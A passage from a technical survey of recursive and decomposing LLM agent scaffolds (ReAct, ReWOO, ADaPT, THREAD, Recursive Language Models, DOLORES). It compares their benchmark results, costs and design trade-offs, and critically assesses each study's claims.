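ReWOO, the method that Xu and colleagues proposed, instead plans every search before it has any results. A model call named the Planner writes all the steps at once, using placeholders for missing results as the method of Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues does. A program runs the steps, and a final model call, the Solver, answers the question using the plan and the results. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, ReWOO used about 2,000 tokens per question and ReAct about 9,800. Accuracy was similar, at 42.4% for ReWOO and 40.8% for ReAct. Much of the saving came from the six worked examples, which ReAct processed again at every step, so an agent that needs no examples would save fewer tokens. Planning without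 results can also leave later steps without the information they need. In some runs, the Planner's steps relied on a person's page giving their age, but the page didn't include it.

Xu and colleagues also made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to zero, although the same model answered 37.8% of the questions correctly with no tools at all. The ReAct agent often alternated between its two tools until it ran out of context. ReWOO's accuracy fell to 13.2%. It couldn't get stuck like this because its plan had a fixed number of steps and the Solver had to answer at the end. The test is extreme, since no rewording of a query could have helped, but it shows that a ReAct agent also needs a rule for when to stop searching and answer from what it has.

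### Delegation as one more tool

A small change turns a ReAct agent into a recursive decomposer. The scaffold adds an action, `ask[subquestion]`, and runs it by starting another copy of the same loop:

```
react(question, depth):
    context = instructions + question
    repeat up to the step limit:
        thought, action = model(context)
        context = context + thought + action
        if action is finish[answer]:
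            return answer
        if action is ask[subquestion]:
            if depth > 0:
                observation = react(subquestion, depth - 1)
            else:
                observation = "You cannot delegate further."
        else:
            observation = run(action)
        context = context + observation
    return "no answer"
```

On the Lost Gravity question, the root could write `ask[Which company made Lost Gravity?]` and get back "Mack Rides". It could then write `ask[In what country is Mack Rides based?]`, get back "Germany", and finish. Its transcript would contain two questions and two short answers, while the search results would stay in the two sub-agents' transcripts. The root writes the second subquestion after it has the first answer, so it can handle chains that the parallel recipe can't.

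The same scaffold covers both designs. A root agent that only searches is a plain ReAct agent. If it only asks subquestions, it is a decomposer that writes them one at a time, much like Decomposed Prompting. Most questions probably need both searches and subquestions, because a simple lookup isn't worth a separate agent. Without the depth setting, a sub-agent could pass its whole question to another sub-agent, which could do the same.

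This idea is about as old as ReAct. In 2022, Stuhlmüller and colleagues outlined a final chapter in which the recursive question-answerer could also search the web, run Python and check answers, and would ask its subquestions one after another. They never wrote the chapter and left the program as an exercise.

### A ReAct loop as a recursive call

One can also build a ReAct loop from recursive calls. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system where the model acts by writing Scala code. The basic operation is `agent(task)`. When the program reaches this call, the model writes code to do the task, and that code can use any function or variable available at that point. Tools are ordinary functions, and the code can contain further calls to `agent`.

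A ReAct loop is then a piece of code that uses a tool and ends by calling `agent` again with the same task. In simplified form, the Lost Gravity run could be:

```
round 1:   page1 = search("Lost Gravity")
           agent(task)
round 2:   page2 = search("Mack Rides")
           agent(task)
round 3:   "Germany"
```

The task stays the same, but each call has more information. In round 2 the model has `page1`, which contains the maker's name, and in round 3 it has both pages and can answer directly. This is called tail recursion because the function calls itself as its last step. Round 1 has nothing left to do after its call to `agent`, so it returns that call's result, and "Germany" passes back through all the rounds unchanged.

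A ReAct step and a subquestion can both be recursive calls. A ReAct step passes on the original question and everything found so far, and gets back the final answer. A subquestion passes on a smaller question with little or no history, and the parent still has to combine the result with other results. Intermediate versions are possible. In LACUNA, a call with a smaller task can still use the values that the surrounding code has produced, so a sub-call about Mack Rides could also use the page about the roller coaster.

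LACUNA also catches some tool errors before any of the model's code runs. The caller states what type of result it needs, such as a number or a list of names, and a compiler checks the code. If the code uses a tool that doesn't exist or would return the wrong type, the compiler rejects all of it, and the model gets the error messages and tries again. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code the model wrote, and questions needed 0.7 retries on average. The check can't catch a wrong fact, such as "Germany" in place of "the Netherlands", because both are valid strings.

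With that model, LACUNA answered 27.1% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, using an average of 15.5 searches per question. Zhao and colleagues didn't run an ordinary ReAct agent on the same questions, so the score doesn't show whether the code format helps or hurts. They did compare the two kinds of agent on simulated customer-service conversations, where LACUNA completed 76.0% of the tasks and an agent with ordinary tool calls completed 90.0%. They call this "on par", but a 14-point gap over 392 tasks is large.

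### ADaPT: splitting only after a failure

A program that splits every question wastes calls on easy ones. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADAPT*, avoid this by splitting a task only after a direct attempt has failed. Their method, ADaPT, works as follows:

1. An executor, which is a ReAct agent, tries the whole task. It ends by writing "task completed" or "task failed".
2. If it reports failure, a second model prompt, the planner, splits the task into a few steps, typically three to five.
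3. A fixed program runs the same procedure on each step, so the executor tries the step first and the planner splits it only if that fails. This continues down to a maximum depth.

The planner also joins the steps with AND or OR. Steps joined by AND must all succeed in order, while steps joined by OR are alternatives, and the program stops at the first success. Suppose the task in the household game ALFWorld is to put a clean mug on a desk, and the executor fails. The planner splits the task into finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on the desk. If the executor then can't find a mug, the planner splits only that step, into looking on the countertop OR in the cabinet.

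Prasad and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld, on the shopping site WebShop, and on TextCraft, a game they created in which the agent crafts items from *Minecraft* recipes. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| ReAct with repeated attempts | 47.8 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| One plan at the start, then execution | 43.3 | 17.0 | 27.0 |
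| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44.0 | 52.0 |

Repeating ReAct took a similar number of model calls and helped little or not at all, so extra attempts don't explain ADaPT's gain. Planning once at the start didn't help much either, except on TextCraft. ADaPT also adjusted to task difficulty. In TextCraft, the agent may have to craft some ingredients before it can complete a recipe, and ADaPT used more layers of decomposition when recipes had more layers of ingredients. On recipes with three layers, ReAct succeeded 1.8% of the time and ADaPT 38.7%.

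None of these tasks is question answering, and the method probably would not transfer easily. ADaPT relies on the executor to detect its own failures. In a household game this is usually easy, because the game's replies show whether the agent is holding the mug, and Prasad and colleagues found that the executor's reports closely matched the true outcomes. A question-answering agent gets no such signal when its answer is wrong. An agent that reads only the first page about Lost Gravity might answer "the Netherlands" and report success, and ADaPT would then never split the question. Prasad and colleagues suggest that better self-evaluation might extend the method to question answering.

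The search agents that Xia and colleagues studied often gave up or expressed doubt when they failed, which gives some reason for optimism. A scaffold could treat either response as a failure and split the question, but it would still miss wrong answers that the agents gave confidently.

### THREAD: pausing to start a child

In ADaPT, a fixed program decides when to split a task. *THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) leaves this decision to the model, which can delegate at any point while writing. When the model writes a special marker, the scaffold pauses it and starts a sub-call, known as a child thread. The child starts children of its own if necessary and prints a result. The scaffold then adds the result to the parent's text, and the parent continues writing.

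Two functions define the hand-off. If Y is the text in the parent's thread so far, the child starts from φ(Y). If the child's finished text is Z, the parent gets back ψ(Z):

Y → Y + ψ(Z), where Z is the text of a child started with φ(Y)

φ and ψ can each be any function of the text, including another model that rewrites it. In the experiments, φ took the last line of the parent's text, and ψ took whatever the child printed at the end. Every thread also got the same worked examples.

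Schroeder and colleagues let the model store facts in variables, which φ replaces with their values. If the parent has stored "Mack Rides" in a variable called `maker`, the child reads that name in the last line instead of just "the maker".

The model uses the same marker whether it is waiting for a tool or a child, so a search result and a child's answer arrive in the same way. Delegation is in effect another tool, as it is with the `ask` action.

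Schroeder and colleagues ran the same three tasks with GPT-3.5:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 53.7 | 37 | 20.5 |
| ADaPT | 82.1 | 44 | 52.5 |
| THREAD | 95.5 | 49 | 93.5 |

ReAct and ADaPT scored about ten points higher on ALFWorld in Schroeder and colleagues' tests than in Prasad and colleagues' earlier paper, probably because Schroeder's team wrote separate examples for each type of household job, while Prasad's team used one prompt for all of them. With general examples, THREAD still scored 95.5% using GPT-3.5, but its score fell from 71.6% to 49.3% using the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

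They also tested THREAD on two sets of questions they had built themselves. One has 140 questions about public statistics, such as whether asthma rates rose faster in Boston or Los Angeles. The other has 160 questions about the records of intensive-care patients. With GPT-3.5, THREAD answered 77.1% of the first set and 71.3% of the second, compared with 41.4% and 43.1% for the best alternative, which wrote programs and checked their intermediate results. The answers to both sets come from tables of data. An agent looking for an unknown document has a different problem, because it first has to find out which document to look for.

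Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that passing only a single line to the child can leave it without information it needs. They also note that a failed child may not return enough information for its parent to correct the mistake, and they added no special handling for errors.

### Sub-agents in a current product

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, works much like the loop with an `ask` action. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the main agent starts a sub-agent by calling a tool named Agent with a prompt. The sub-agent has a fresh context, and the prompt is the only part of the hand-off that the main agent writes, so it has to include every file path and decision the sub-agent needs. The sub-agent's searches and tool results stay in its own context, and only its final message returns to the main agent.

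The main agent decides when to delegate, based on a short description of each sub-agent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists several built-in ones, including Explore, which can search and read files but not change them. The main agent chooses a quick, medium or very thorough search when it calls Explore. Explore is meant for code, but it has the same purpose as a search leaf, to keep long results out of the main context.

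Some features let sub-agents do more than a simple question-and-answer function can. By default, a sub-agent runs in the background and its report arrives in a later turn, so a slow one doesn't hold up the main agent unless the next step needs the result. The main agent can also resume a finished sub-agent, which still has its full history, and ask it for details missing from its report. Or it can start a fork, a sub-agent that begins with a copy of the entire conversation. A fork has the background that a fresh sub-agent lacks, but it starts with a long context. Like any other sub-agent, it returns only its final message.

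Sub-agents can start sub-agents of their own, so a single request can grow into a tree. Developers can limit how deep the tree goes, how many sub-agents run at once and how much the whole run spends. If the main agent tries to start too many at once, the tool returns an error message, which the agent can respond to like any other observation.

Claude Code also reports some failures that the *Primer* function would hide. If a sub-agent stops at its turn limit, the scaffold marks its output as partial, and the scaffold never returns a server error as the sub-agent's answer. But if a sub-agent finds nothing useful, guesses and finishes normally, its output is not marked, so the main agent still depends on the sub-agent to report that it guessed.

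## Recursive Language Models: subquestions asked from code

An agent with an `ask` action has to write out every subquestion, one tool call at a time. This works for a four-hop question, but not for a task that needs a separate small question about each of a thousand lines. A loop in code could generate all thousand. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents a scaffold in which the model writes that code.

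A recursive language model, or RLM, is an ordinary model inside this scaffold. From the outside it looks like a single model call that takes a prompt and returns text, but the prompt can be far longer than the model's context window. The small trained models of Yang and colleagues have the same name, but they write each subproblem as part of their own text and don't run any code.

### The input as a variable

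The scaffold keeps the input in a REPL. This is short for read-eval-print loop, an interactive programming session that runs code, keeps variables and returns whatever the code prints. If the task is a question about a set of documents, the documents go into a variable. The root gets only a short description of that variable. In outline, the paper's Algorithm 1 is:

```
rlm(prompt):
    repl = new session with prompt stored as a variable
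    add a function to repl that sends any text to a sub-call
    history = [length of prompt, short prefix, how to read parts of it]
    repeat:
        code = model(history)
        printed = run code in repl
        history = history + code + [length of printed, short prefix]
        if the variable Final is set in repl:
            return Final
```

The root's code can print a passage, but the scaffold cuts off long output. The root therefore has to keep long texts in variables and send them to sub-calls.

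For the Lost Gravity question, the root could write the following, where `ask` starts a sub-call with a question and a text:

```
pages = [d for d in documents if "Lost Gravity" in d]
maker = ask("Name only the company that made Lost Gravity.", pages[0])
pages = [d for d in documents if maker in d]
country = ask("In what country is " + maker + " based?", pages[0])
print(maker, country)
```

The code puts the first answer into the second subquestion, as Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues' scheduler does with placeholders. It also uses that answer as a search term, so the answer must be exact. If the sub-call returned "It was Mack Rides" instead of "Mack Rides", the third line would find no pages and the code would stop with an error. The root would get the error message in its next turn and could fix the code.

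The root works much like a ReAct agent. Its action is a piece of code, its observation is the start of the printed output, and it chooses each step after reading the last result. Unlike a ReAct agent, it keeps the long texts in the REPL and can start any number of sub-calls with a single action.

The root's own transcript still grows. If the window holds K tokens and each turn adds c tokens, the root can take at most K/c turns. With GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens per turn, that is 136 turns.

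The maximum recursion depth determines what the sub-calls can do. At depth 0, the root model has only its code and makes no sub-calls. At depth 1, a sub-call is a plain model call that reads the text it receives and answers. At depth 2 or more, a sub-call can be another RLM, with its own REPL and loop.

### Three flaws in the usual loop

Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a more common kind of scaffold, their Algorithm 2. It also has code, search and sub-calls:

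```
agent(prompt):
    history = [list of actions, prompt]                    flaw 1
    repeat:
        action, value = model(history)
        if action is Finish:
            return value                                   flaw 2
        output = run(action, value)                        flaw 3
        history = history + action + value + output
        if history is too long:
            history = compact(history)
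```

The first flaw is that the whole prompt goes into the model's context, so the prompt can't be longer than the context window. This matters less for an agent that starts with a short question and searches an outside collection, but the search results still fill its transcript until the scaffold has to compact it.

The second is that the model has to write the final answer itself, token by token, which limits the answer's length. An RLM can instead return a variable that its code has filled. In one run, the code built a list of 8,515 pairs, which would take a model a very long time to write out.

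The third flaw is that running code and starting a sub-call are separate actions, so code can't start sub-calls. To ask a question about each of 1,000 lines, the model would have to write 1,000 separate requests, whereas in an RLM it can write one loop. The `ask` action and THREAD's child threads have the same limitation, because the model must write out each sub-call.

### A search over 1,000 documents

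In one published run, GPT-5 used this on a multi-hop question. The question describes a vegetable stew with fish, a town festival named after the stew, and a beauty pageant at the festival's thirteenth anniversary, and asks who won the pageant. The variable contained 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens.

The root first wrote code that searched every document for a list of keywords. Some keywords, such as "beauty pageant", came from the question, and others came from the model's own knowledge, including "dinengdeng" (a Filipino stew) and the name of a Philippine province. The printed snippets led the root to one article, which it sent to a sub-call. The sub-call returned the name Maria Dalmacio. Two more sub-calls confirmed the details, and the root gave the correct answer. The run cost 7.9 cents.

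The keyword search reduced 1,000 documents to one, partly because GPT-5 could guess the dish. The root could probably have printed and read the article without a sub-call.

### Results with GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 as the root model, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. They took 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and paired each with 1,000 documents, including all those needed for the answer. They also took 50 Oolong questions that require labelling the lines of a 131,000-token input.

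"Recursive Language Models" also introduces OOLONG-Pairs, a harder version of OOLONG with 20 questions about inputs of 32,000 tokens. Each question asks for all pairs of users that meet some condition, such as both having at least one line about a place or an abbreviation. The score is the F1 of the list of pairs.

The "code agent" in the table is CodeAct, a ReAct agent that can run code but has the input in its context. On BrowseComp-Plus, the version without sub-calls searched the documents with BM25. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, received the input as files.

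| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 (input too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code agent, no sub-calls | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Code agent with sub-calls | 0.0 (input too long) | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| Agent with compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with files | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
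| RLM, depth 2 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, nearly all of the improvement came without recursion. The RLM with no sub-calls (depth 0) scored 37 points higher than the code agent with keyword search. Sub-calls added 3.3 points, or five questions out of 150. OpenCode scored higher than any RLM. Like the depth-0 RLM, it keeps the documents outside the context window and lets the model search them with its own commands.

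The 37-point gap probably overstates the advantage over a good search agent. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 with BM25 scored 55.9% on the full collection. The code agent scored lower on a collection a hundredth of the size, so it was probably a weak baseline, although the settings and question samples differed. In a separate test on 20 questions, Zhang and colleagues found that a plain ReAct agent with BM25 also continued to perform reasonably well as the number of documents grew.

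On OOLONG, the RLM with no sub-calls kept the text outside the context window but scored 8 points lower than GPT-5 reading the whole input. Code can count labels, but keyword rules can't reliably tell whether a question is about a person or a place. Sub-calls can read the lines and label them, and they raised the score by 20 points. Going from depth 1 to depth 3 added only 2 more points, equivalent to one question.

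On OOLONG-Pairs, the score rose with each increase in depth, from 43.9 to 76.0. Once the sub-calls have labelled the lines, code can form all the pairs, but labelling errors compound. If 90% of users are labelled correctly, both users are labelled correctly in only about 81% of pairs. With only 20 questions, the size of each increase is uncertain. It is also unclear why OpenCode scored so much lower than the RLM with no sub-calls, though one likely reason is that an RLM can return a long list from a variable.

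These results suggest that recursion matters most when a model has to read nearly all of the text. A multi-hop question usually needs only a few documents out of many, so most of the gain there comes from keeping the text outside the context window and searching it with code.

### Costs and run times

On BrowseComp-Plus, the RLM cost $0.44 per question with no sub-calls, $0.99 at depth 1, $0.55 at depth 2 and $0.51 at depth 3. The code agent with keyword search cost $0.71. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would cost $1.50 to $2.75 per question, if they fit in its context window. The RLM costs less because its code discards most of the documents without any model reading them.

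Cost varied widely between runs. On OOLONG at depth 2, the mean cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. The median RLM run was cheaper than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average. These runs are probably also why the average doesn't rise steadily with depth.

RLM runs can also be very slow, because this implementation made all its sub-calls one after another. Running independent sub-calls in parallel would save much of that time.

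### When more depth makes things worse

Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model, for both the root call and the sub-calls. CodeQA, in the table, is a set of multiple-choice questions about large code repositories.

| Maximum depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus, 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
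| 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

More depth clearly lowered the score on CodeQA, and on OOLONG the score fell by 22 points between depth 1 and depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder's code contained many more of these errors than GPT-5's, and from depth 2 on, the sub-calls also write code, so they can fail in the same way.

This doesn't explain the 23-point gain on BrowseComp-Plus, which is also an exception to the pattern with GPT-5. The gain may occur because a sub-call with its own REPL can search a group of documents and try again if it finds nothing, while a plain sub-call can only read the text it gets. This would help most when the root is bad at searching.

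Qwen3-Coder also wasted much of its work. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, it used sub-calls to label the lines and built a full list of pairs in a variable. It repeated this process several times, then wrote a wrong answer directly instead of using the variable. Its prompt also needed an extra warning, because without one the model could make thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) ran the published code with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Wang tested them on OOLONG, with inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens, and on S-NIAH, in which the model has to find one planted fact in a long text.

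| Method | S-NIAH, DeepSeek | S-NIAH, Kimi | OOLONG, DeepSeek | OOLONG, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 100 | 0 | 86.6 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 85 | 90 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 70 | 90 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

Wang concludes that depth 1 helps on complex tasks and that depth 2 makes models overthink. The evidence that depth 1 helps is weak. DeepSeek scored 0 because it wrote long explanations instead of the short answers the scoring program requires, although it had found the answers. Kimi, which did follow the format, lost 27 points at depth 1. Its inputs were short enough to read directly, so the RLM could help little.

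The second part is also uncertain, because each condition had only one run of 20 questions. Kimi's drop on OOLONG from depth 1 to depth 2 amounts to one question, and DeepSeek's to less than two. The increase in run time is much clearer. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question by itself, 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2.

Some failures show how a hand-off can go wrong. One S-NIAH question asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in the text. At depth 2, DeepSeek answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126), evidently from memory instead of from the text. In another run, Kimi returned a line of Python that would have printed the answer, instead of the answer.

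### Long reasoning instead of long input

RLMs can also help when the input is short but the solution is long. LongCoT-mini is a set of problems made of many subproblems, where later subproblems depend on the answers to earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on it, alone and as an RLM of depth 1. They also added a long set of hints on how to decompose the problems.

| Method | Overall | Logic | Chess | Mathematics | Computer science | Chemistry |
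|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | 28.6 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 37.0 | 32.0 | 27.0 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 86.7 | 93.0 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 50.0 |
| RLM with hints | 65.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 |

The hints describe a decomposition into a graph of subproblems:

1. A sub-call lists the subproblems, copies each one word for word and notes which others it depends on.
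2. The root sends out all the subproblems that are ready, each in its own sub-call with the earlier answers it needs.
3. The root has each answer checked before any later subproblem uses it, for example by asking again in different words.
4. When all the answers are in, code puts them together. The root does no mathematics itself.

Without these hints, the RLM did much better than the plain model on logic and chess but much worse on mathematics and computer science. According to the hints, a root model that tries to solve the problems itself in the REPL scores close to zero, which is consistent with the RLM's score of 5.6 in mathematics. So the model could start sub-calls but did not reliably use them well.

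The same kind of hint lowered the overall score of the plain model, which had to carry out the whole plan in one chain of thought. In mathematics, though, the plain model with hints scored higher than the RLM with hints, 37.0 to 32.0. Zhang and colleagues didn't test an RLM without sub-calls here, so some of the gain in logic and chess may come simply from being able to run code.

### How much does recursion contribute?

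In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argue that recursion is not the main reason RLMs work. They reran the RLM using GPT-5, with and without sub-calls. Sub-calls lowered the score from 89.7 to 86.0 on BrowseComp-Plus and from 65.2 to 59.5 on CodeQA, but raised it from 50.5 to 53.0 on OOLONG. In the original tests, sub-calls had helped slightly on BrowseComp-Plus. The two BrowseComp-Plus results suggest that sub-calls make almost no difference to multi-hop search with GPT-5.

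Alizadeh and colleagues also found that RLMs often did worse than the plain model on inputs under 131,000 tokens, as Kimi did in Wang's test. But they did not test on OOLONG-Pairs, where recursion had helped GPT-5 most, so their results don't rule out a large benefit on similar tasks.

Their own method runs the RLM eight times and keeps the runs that agree with the most common answer. It then picks the run with the best combination of stated confidence and short reasoning. Without sub-calls, this scored 94.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 86.0 for one run of the standard RLM. The runs happen in parallel, so the waiting time is similar, but the method makes roughly eight times as many model calls. Since the runs it keeps all have the same answer, most of the gain should come from the majority vote. The single-run comparisons are therefore better evidence about recursion.

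In all these tests, the documents were already in the REPL, but a web search agent has to find them first. Prime Intellect, an AI company that trains models for this scaffold, tested that case in its post *Recursive Language Models* (2026) using DeepDive, a set of hard web research questions. In this version of the RLM, only the sub-calls can search the web, so the root never reads a web page and has to delegate all the research.

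With GPT-5-mini, the RLM did worse than an ordinary agent with the same search tools. It did slightly better when prompted to split the question into smaller ones, research them in parallel and follow up on any gaps. With GLM 4.6, the RLM nearly doubled the ordinary agent's score without this advice, but fell to little more than half of that score with it, because the model made fewer sub-calls. Each test had only 50 questions, but the results suggest that current models are unreliable at choosing when to delegate a search.

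Prime Intellect's Oolong results also depended on the type of text. The RLM did much better than GPT-5-mini alone on the game transcripts, partly because the longest inputs didn't fit in the plain model's context window. It did worse than GPT-5-mini alone on the synthetic lists, and worse still when the prompt encouraged sub-calls. When the lists came with their labels, the RLM answered perfectly at any length using text-matching code and no sub-calls. On mathematics problems, it did worse than the same model with an ordinary Python tool. The RLM was also slower on every task.

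### Loops that the model does not write

Letting the model write its own loops is flexible, but the code can crash, start too many sub-calls or never finish. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaces this model-written code with a few fixed operations, such as splitting a text, calling a model on each piece, filtering the results and merging them. A planner chooses the operations and the size of the pieces before the run starts.

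The number of calls is then known in advance. If each split makes k pieces and there are d layers of splits, the run needs kᵈ leaf calls and one call to identify the type of task. For example, splitting a 128,000-token text in half until the pieces have 8,000 tokens takes four layers and 17 calls.

Roy and colleagues compared this with the standard RLM on nine open models and four tasks. The fixed operations did better in 29 of the 36 comparisons and were about three to six times as fast. They did better in all 12 comparisons with the weakest models but only 6 of 12 with the strongest. On OOLONG-Pairs, they raised the average score from 17.1 to 45.7. On CodeQA, where a good strategy depends on how the repository is organised, strong models often did better with their own code. None of the four tasks was a multi-hop search, which is harder to plan in advance because each search depends on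 the results of the last one.

*LCM* (2026) describes a similar design. The model makes one tool call that specifies a file, a prompt and an output format, and the scaffold applies the prompt to every item in the file.

*Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) instead deals with the root's growing transcript. When one root stops, a new one continues with the results saved at the hand-off. With GPT-5-mini, this method scored 38% on Oolong's game transcripts, compared with 14% for the same model with ordinary tool calls. The comparison doesn't include a standard RLM, so it doesn't show how much the chaining adds.

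### Whole agents as sub-calls

A coding agent that works on files already has much of what an RLM offers. In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex a folder with all the BrowseComp-Plus documents. Using only ordinary file commands, Codex answered 88.5% of 200 questions, compared with 72.5% for a ReAct agent with a neural retriever, both using GPT-5. They left the RLM out of this test because it would have taken too long on the full collection. The Codex result is further evidence that keeping text in files can help multi-hop search even without recursion.

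The comparison on Oolong-Synthetic, the half of Oolong made up of artificial lists, did include the RLM. The ReAct agent scored 31.39%, GPT-5 reading the text directly scored 59.22%, the RLM scored 64.38% and Codex scored 71.75%. Codex mostly wrote scripts that labelled the lines using keyword patterns, and it improved the patterns after checking the results.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The main agent writes a script that starts many sub-agents in parallel, and each sub-agent is a full agent that can read files, run code and start its own sub-agents. The sub-agents write their results to a shared file, and the script combines them. In a depth-1 RLM, by contrast, a sub-call can only read the text it receives and answer.

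With GPT-5, this scored 81.36% on 199 Oolong-Synthetic questions, 9.6 points higher than Codex and 17 points higher than the RLM. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 89.77%. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gain over Codex to the scaffold, because both used the same model.

The scaffold probably helped, but the test doesn't show which part of it was responsible. Lumer and colleagues took the baseline scores from Cao and colleagues rather than running the baselines themselves. Their confidence interval for the gain over Codex, 4.2 to 14.8 points, ignores any uncertainty in the Codex score. They also wrongly say that an RLM can't run code in this setting, when its root works by running code. They didn't vary the recursion depth, so the gain may come entirely from the first layer of sub-agents, and they didn't measure the cost.

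The average also hides a large difference between short and long inputs. With GPT-5, the score was at least 86.7% at every length up to 64,000 tokens, which all fit easily in the model's window. At the six lengths from 131,000 to 4 million tokens, it ranged from 53.3% to 80.0%, with about 15 questions at each length. Some of the points lost on long inputs came from runs where the main agent tried to answer alone instead of starting sub-agents.

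## Tests of the two designs on the same questions

A fair test of ReAct against decomposition uses the same model, tools, retriever and token budget for both agents. Any of these can change the result as much as the design does. A better retriever alone raised GPT-5's score on BrowseComp-Plus by 14 points. In the tests by Xia and colleagues, sub-agents raised accuracy but made more than twice as many tool calls as plain ReAct.

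The token budget is the hardest of the four to match. Because a ReAct agent rereads its growing transcript, two runs with the same number of turns can use very different numbers of tokens. Setting an equal limit doesn't guarantee equal use, because an agent that stops early leaves most of its budget unused. Worked examples in a prompt, if written for one benchmark, can show an agent how to solve that benchmark's questions, so both agents need examples of similar quality.

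None of the tests below meets all of these conditions.

### DOLORES, a recursive agent with worked examples

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) presents DOLORES, a recursive agent that works in a REPL, as an RLM does. Its code can call `llm`, which runs a plain model for jobs such as extracting a name from a page, or `dolores`, which starts another copy of the agent with its own REPL.

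The main addition is a set of worked examples that show the model how to split tasks. In one, the task is to find the volleyball court in the "City by the Bay" where tie-breaks decided the most tournament matches. A plain model call identifies the city as San Francisco, and a sub-agent lists its courts. For each court, one sub-agent finds the match scores and another counts the tie-breaks. Code then picks the court with the highest count.

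The DOLORES paper compares its scaffold with four others running the same models. Two are ReAct agents, one that makes ordinary tool calls and one, CodeAct, that writes its actions as code. The other two, the RLM and an open version of Deep Research, decompose questions. In the open Deep Research, a manager passes subquestions to search agents.

The multi-hop questions in SynthWorlds and PhantomWiki, two of the four benchmarks, are about invented people and things, so a model can't answer them from memory. DeepSearchQA requires web research, and the Oolong questions are about long game transcripts, which didn't fit in the context of ReAct or Deep Research. Scores are out of 100.

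| Model | Benchmark | ReAct | CodeAct | Deep Research | RLM | DOLORES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | SynthWorlds | 17.6 | 26.8 | 20.6 | 5.8 | 30.5 |
| | PhantomWiki | 14.4 | 15.3 | 12.0 | 4.3 | 17.2 |
| | DeepSearchQA | 12.4 | 14.9 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 16.1 |
| | Oolong | – | 4.5 | – | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | SynthWorlds | 22.8 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 16.9 | 34.6 |
| | PhantomWiki | 16.7 | 25.2 | 21.2 | 16.0 | 36.9 |
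| | DeepSearchQA | 17.7 | 21.3 | 23.0 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| | Oolong | – | 6.0 | – | 7.7 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SynthWorlds | 30.0 | 48.0 | 30.8 | 40.1 | 35.9 |
| | PhantomWiki | 24.4 | 38.1 | 16.0 | 27.0 | 51.2 |
| | DeepSearchQA | 15.5 | 18.4 | 12.7 | 17.5 | 18.7 |
| | Oolong | – | 7.9 | – | 6.4 | 15.1 |

DOLORES had the highest score in 11 of the 12 rows. The team reports an average relative improvement of 24.8% over the strongest baseline, but the average difference is only 3.4 points. On Oolong with the Llama model, for example, a rise from 7.9 to 15.1 counts as an improvement of 91%. On DeepSearchQA, the lead was 0.3 to 1.2 points, less than the standard error of about 2 points.

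The table doesn't support the team's further claim that DOLORES with the 8B model beat every 32B baseline in more than half of the settings. The 8B version beat them all only on SynthWorlds. On Oolong it scored 7.6, just behind the 32B RLM's 7.7.

Among the baselines, CodeAct, a ReAct agent, beat Deep Research in eight of nine comparisons and the RLM in ten of twelve. So two of the three systems in the experiment that decompose questions usually did worse than CodeAct, which doesn't.

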